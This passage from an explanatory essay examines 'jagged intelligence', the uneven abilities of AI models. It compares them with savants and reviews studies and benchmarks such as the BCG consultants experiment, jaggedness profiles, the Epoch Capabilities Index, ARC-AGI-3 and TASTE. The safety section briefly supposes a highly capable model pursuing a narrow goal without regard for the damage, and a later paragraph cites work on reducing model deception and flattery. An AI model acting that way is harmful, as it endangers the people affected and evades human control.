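Brock is arguing against people who describe AI progress as movement along a line. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay *Situational Awareness*, compared successive models to a preschooler, an elementary school pupil and a smart high school student. If Michell is right, people who make such claims first need to show that there is a quantity to measure. Researchers can count the problems a model solves, or rank models on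 a test, without settling that.

### How savants differ from language models

Most savants have a few outstanding skills and broad disabilities. Recent language models are almost the reverse, with broad skills and scattered gaps. Their recall also covers most subjects that people write about, while a typical savant's covers one. Peek is a closer match than most savants because his memory covered many subjects, but he still needed help with everyday life.

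A savant's weaknesses are also easier to anticipate than a language model's. Peek's father knew that his son needed help with buttons and could plan for it. A model may answer a question correctly and then fail when someone adds an irrelevant detail. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant facts to simple arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Several models then did much worse. Those models are now old, but the example shows why a user may not anticipate a gap. Mitchell says that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in humans, but not in AI.

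Training may also affect savants and models differently. Treffert advises families and teachers to "train the talent", because he has found that working on a savant's special skill can also improve language, social skills and independence. His evidence is mostly case histories and a school programme for autistic students. If he is right, training a savant's strongest skill can improve very different ones, whereas in Karpathy's account, training a model on mathematics and code mainly improves those subjects and ones close to them.

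### Karpathy on whether people are jagged

Karpathy's remarks about human ability seem to conflict. In the 2024 post that Wang reproduced, he wrote that many human abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. In June 2025 he said models make mistakes that basically no human would. But in his review of that year, he shared a drawing of human and AI abilities and said he liked it for showing that human intelligence is "also jagged in its own different way".

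The first and last remarks can both be true, because abilities can correlate across people, or grow together during childhood, while each person still has strengths and weaknesses. Spearman's formula describes this pattern. But Karpathy's emphasis has changed, since in 2024 he presented models as the exception.

The remark about errors that no human would make is too strong if taken literally. Children who are new to decimals often think 9.11 is greater than 9.9, because 11 is greater than 9. The error is strange in a system that can also solve advanced mathematics problems, but even this combination has a human parallel in the savants who can find prime numbers but can't do simple sums. Karpathy's point holds for most people, and savants are the clearest exceptions.

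Karpathy's contrast between animals and ghosts is also a reason to be careful with the *Rain Man* comparison. Savants, like all people, are animals in his sense, so their uneven abilities could resemble a language model's and still have entirely different causes.

### Whether a model is one mind

Mitchell objects to a more basic assumption, that a language model is an individual mind. In The Yale Review, she argues that giving a model an IQ test treats it as one. Some scholars instead think of language models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, libraries or markets, which give people access to what others have learned. On that view, the comparison with a savant starts from a mistaken premise, because people do not expect a library that holds every number in the phone book to be able to make change for a dollar.

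She also points out that tests for people make assumptions about who takes them, such as that they have not memorised large parts of the internet. A person who passes the bar exam has probably learned to reason about unfamiliar cases, but a model might pass partly by recalling similar questions. In that case, its score may be a much weaker guide to how well it would work as a lawyer.

Mitchell's objection to the tests is stronger than the comparison with a library. A model can write software and work through a new mathematics problem, which a library cannot do. But the objection to the tests holds whether or not a model is a mind. Peek certainly had a mind, and the psychologists who tested him still decided that his IQ did not describe it.

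## How uneven AI abilities are when measured

The psychologists who tested Kim Peek could see how uneven his abilities were because they had his scores on each part of the test and knew how other people did on the same parts. Researchers can test language models in much the same way, but they have to choose the tasks and the people to compare the models with.

### The consultants' experiment

The paper that named the "jagged frontier" reports an experiment with management consultants. It appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in the journal Organization Science in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

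In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Everyone first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's best model), or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts.

About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, or were "inside the frontier". The tasks concerned the launch of a new shoe and included thinking up ideas, analysing the market and writing persuasive text. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks and worked 25.1 per cent faster, and graders rated the quality of their work more than 40 per cent higher. Those who had done worst on the baseline task gained the most.

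The other consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers designed this task to lie outside the frontier. The figures in the spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI got it right. With GPT-4, 60 to 70 per cent did, a drop of 19 percentage points.

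So the same tool improved skilled people's work on one assignment and made it worse on another that looked about as hard. The experiment doesn't show how often consultants get the second kind of assignment, because the researchers used only one, which they chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the boundary they found in 2023 is now of historical interest.

### Jaggedness profiles

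The consultants' results depended on both what GPT-4 could do and how well they used it. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure a model's unevenness directly. Its lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind, is not the Morris whose team measured memorisation.

Their starting point is that jaggedness only makes sense relative to people. People are uneven too, so they compare a model with the average of a group, which can be ordinary adults or experts. If a model is strong and weak in the same places as that group, they call it smooth. For each task they calculate how far the model is from the human average, in human standard deviations:

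z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

They cap z at a limit such as ±3 so that one score far above human level does not outweigh the rest. The full set of z values is the model's jaggedness profile.

Their worked example uses two tests. One is AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition with 15 questions, and the other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the calculation gives:

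mathematics: (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99

visual puzzles: (41 − 64.2) ÷ 22.8 = −1.02

The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the z values. With only two tasks, this is half the distance between them, about 1.50 here. The newer Gemini 3 Pro has z values of 2.29 and 0.47, which give it a J of 0.91. The change in J, about −0.6, is called the temporal trend, and a negative trend means that the newer model's abilities are more even. J fell mainly because the score on the visual puzzles rose from 41 to 75 per cent.

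A J of zero means a model is the same distance from people on every task, so it could be equally bad at all of them.

The example also shows a problem with the index. A model with perfect marks on both tests would still have a J of about 0.47, because its z values would be 2.50 and 1.57. Some of the measured jaggedness comes from how much room each test leaves above the human average. The two human groups also differ, since people who enter a mathematics competition are much better at mathematics than most. Meredith Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration and leave measuring real models over many tasks to future work.

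When measuring unevenness, the choice of tasks matters at least as much as the formula. Three kinds of list have been suggested: cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the tasks for which people actually use AI. A list of cognitive abilities is short and principled, but may leave out things that only machines can do. Practical skills mean more to users, but one European catalogue has about 14,000 of them. Policymakers can learn more about the economy from actual use, but it keeps changing and researchers can record it only afterwards.

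### What jaggedness might mean for safety

Meredith Morris and colleagues think unevenness could make AI either more or less dangerous. A model with superhuman coding skill and little grasp of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the damage. But a very jagged model might be unable to carry out a complicated plan alone, because planning something like a biological attack takes several skills at once. It would keep needing human help, which would give people a chance to stop it.

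They therefore recommend tracking a model's lowest abilities as well as its peaks. They argue that if the lowest abilities improve, new peaks become more likely and the model gets better at combining its skills. AI companies' safety rules mostly focus on dangerous peaks, such as skill at hacking.

They suggest that governments could use the trend in each ability as an early warning. If models were improving especially fast at finding software flaws, a country could strengthen its power grid and banks before attackers had the same tools. They also expect jagged systems to work alongside people, who would keep the tasks the machine does badly. A smooth system might have little effect on jobs until it became cheaper than human workers, and then replace many of them quickly. The main danger for ordinary users is that an impressive answer in one area leads them to trust the model in another. Published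 profiles might help, though they could also confuse people.

These are reasonable hypotheses, but nobody has yet shown that J predicts accidents or job losses. A single index is especially unlikely to be enough to judge a model's safety, since two models can have the same J even if one is strongest at poetry and the other at cyber-attacks.

### Scores that rise together

A model's rank on one test is a good guide to its rank on another, which suggests that models are more than a jumble of separate skills. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in models' scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in typical studies of people.

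In a much larger analysis, *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks on a public leaderboard. They compared six possible structures for the models' abilities, including a single general ability, six unrelated abilities, and a general ability plus a specific one for each benchmark. They fitted each structure to many samples of questions and tested how well it predicted answers they had held back.

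The best structure overall was a general ability plus specific ones, which is essentially Spearman's formula for people. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its predictions scored 0.95, against 0.90 for a general ability alone. A structure with six unrelated abilities also scored 0.95, but it was the worst at explaining how the answers were correlated.

This evidence is weaker than 4,000 models would suggest, because many entries on the leaderboard were modified copies of a few original models and so were not independent. Hardy and colleagues also found that performance did not improve uniformly with size, and that gains on one benchmark could come with losses on another.

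A second difficulty is that early models were bad at everything and later ones are good at most things, which produces high correlations even if the skills have little to do with each other. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to deal with this by looking at shorter periods. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor explained 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks. Among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning, it explained 64 per cent. That would fit Karpathy's view that training on checkable answers improves some skills more than others. However, the later group contained only four models, far too few to establish a decline.

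### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the general pattern to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The difficulty is that few models have taken all the same tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a solution from school examinations, where statisticians compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates a capability C for every model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for every benchmark, so that together they reproduce the known scores as closely as possible:

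expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises as capability increases. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range of plausible values.

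To justify a single score, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, and the spread of release dates also affects these figures.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible reasons why a single score can fit benchmark results well, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves performance everywhere. In the contingent case, the skills are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The scores would look almost the same in either case.

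In that analysis, the general factor captured about half the variation. A second, much weaker pattern distinguished models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefits had apparently not spread to everything else. This is weak evidence for the contingent case, because the pattern was only borderline significant.

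### How both findings can hold

Scores that rise together may seem to contradict jagged intelligence, but they don't. Suppose three invented models and a group of people take tests in law, coding and letter counting:

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 40 | 60 | 85 | 60 |
| Coding | 30 | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Letter counting | 5 | 15 | 30 | 100 |

Across the three models, scores on every pair of tests correlate above 0.99. A model's law score therefore predicts its other two scores almost exactly, and a factor analysis would find one dominant factor. Yet Model C, the best of the three, beats people by 25 points in law and 40 in coding while getting 70 per cent of the letter-counting questions wrong, which people never do.

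The two findings concern different things. A correlation depends on how models' scores differ from one another, not on how high they are. If every model gained 50 points in letter counting, the correlations would stay the same, but most of the gap with people would disappear. Jaggedness depends on the last column, which factor analyses of models leave out. The ECI also leaves it out, because Epoch AI fits the index only to models' results.

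The example also shows that a weakness can shrink while models become more uneven. The gap between the model and people in letter counting falls from 95 points for Model A to 70 for Model C. But the difference between the model's best and worst results, relative to people, grows from 85 points to 110, because law and coding improved faster.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found both patterns in real models. A factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks produced one general factor. They then gave ten leading models tests that psychologists use with patients. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid needlessly reopening boxes. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so remembering was the hard part for them.

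The models always had the full list of moves in their context windows, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a written description accompanied the picture. The human group was small, and most of these models are now more than a year old. Still, the results show that people and models can find different parts of the same task difficult, which a total score would hide.

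### Games without instructions

The sharpest recent change came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the non-profit ARC Prize. Players receive no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends partly on how many actions they take. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the leading models all scored under 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026.

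This puzzled OpenAI, because its model GPT-5.6 Sol also scored badly even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The test setup was part of the explanation. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress the older parts of a long session. With both enabled, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup.

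Newer models improved under both conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's system. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

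The standard setup is fairer for comparing models from different companies. There is a good case for using the adapted setup to compare models with people, because human players do not forget their reasoning between moves. The difference between 70 and 100 per cent therefore seems to come more from what Karpathy called amnesia than from an inability to understand the games.

ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that the model has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. Learning over a longer period may also be harder. In July, before GPT-6 Astra appeared, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

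### Judging research proposals

Models did much worse on TASTE, a test of whether they can judge research on AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of research proposals and asked experienced researchers which they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores, and the test includes only judgements they were very confident about. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. A human expert would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

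Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

With only 92 pairs, someone guessing would often score between 40 and 60 per cent, so small differences between models mean little. The test also measures agreement with experts, who might be wrong about which project would turn out better. Even so, the model that had just completed ARC-AGI-3 could not predict which proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

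This is more striking given what AI achieved in mathematics that month. Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Programs can check such proofs line by line, but they can't check whether a research proposal is promising.

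The same contrast appears within AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods reduced them significantly. The agents could use benchmarks to check whether an idea had worked, whereas a model that takes TASTE has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it.

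### Many skills or general intelligence

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said in April 2026 that AI "does not have general intelligence" but "a lot of different skills". Metz (2026) quotes him in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, shortly after describing ARC-AGI-3, which models were then failing almost completely. Within five months that evidence no longer held, because models had learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people. It is hard to describe this as just one more practised skill.

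Chollet's conclusion could still be right. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of small games tests only part of that. TASTE suggests models still lack at least one kind of judgement that people acquire through experience. The general factor doesn't refute Chollet either, because training many separate skills at the same pace would also produce one. But anyone who says models have only separate skills now has to explain how they learned the rules of the new games in ARC-AGI-3 so quickly.

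In the same article, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas said that "the valleys in the technology are closing". ARC-AGI-3 is very clear confirmation of this. TASTE is a counterexample so far, though three months is a short time and the test is small. Imas's prediction is most likely to hold for weaknesses that a program can measure, as Karpathy's account of verifiable rewards would suggest.
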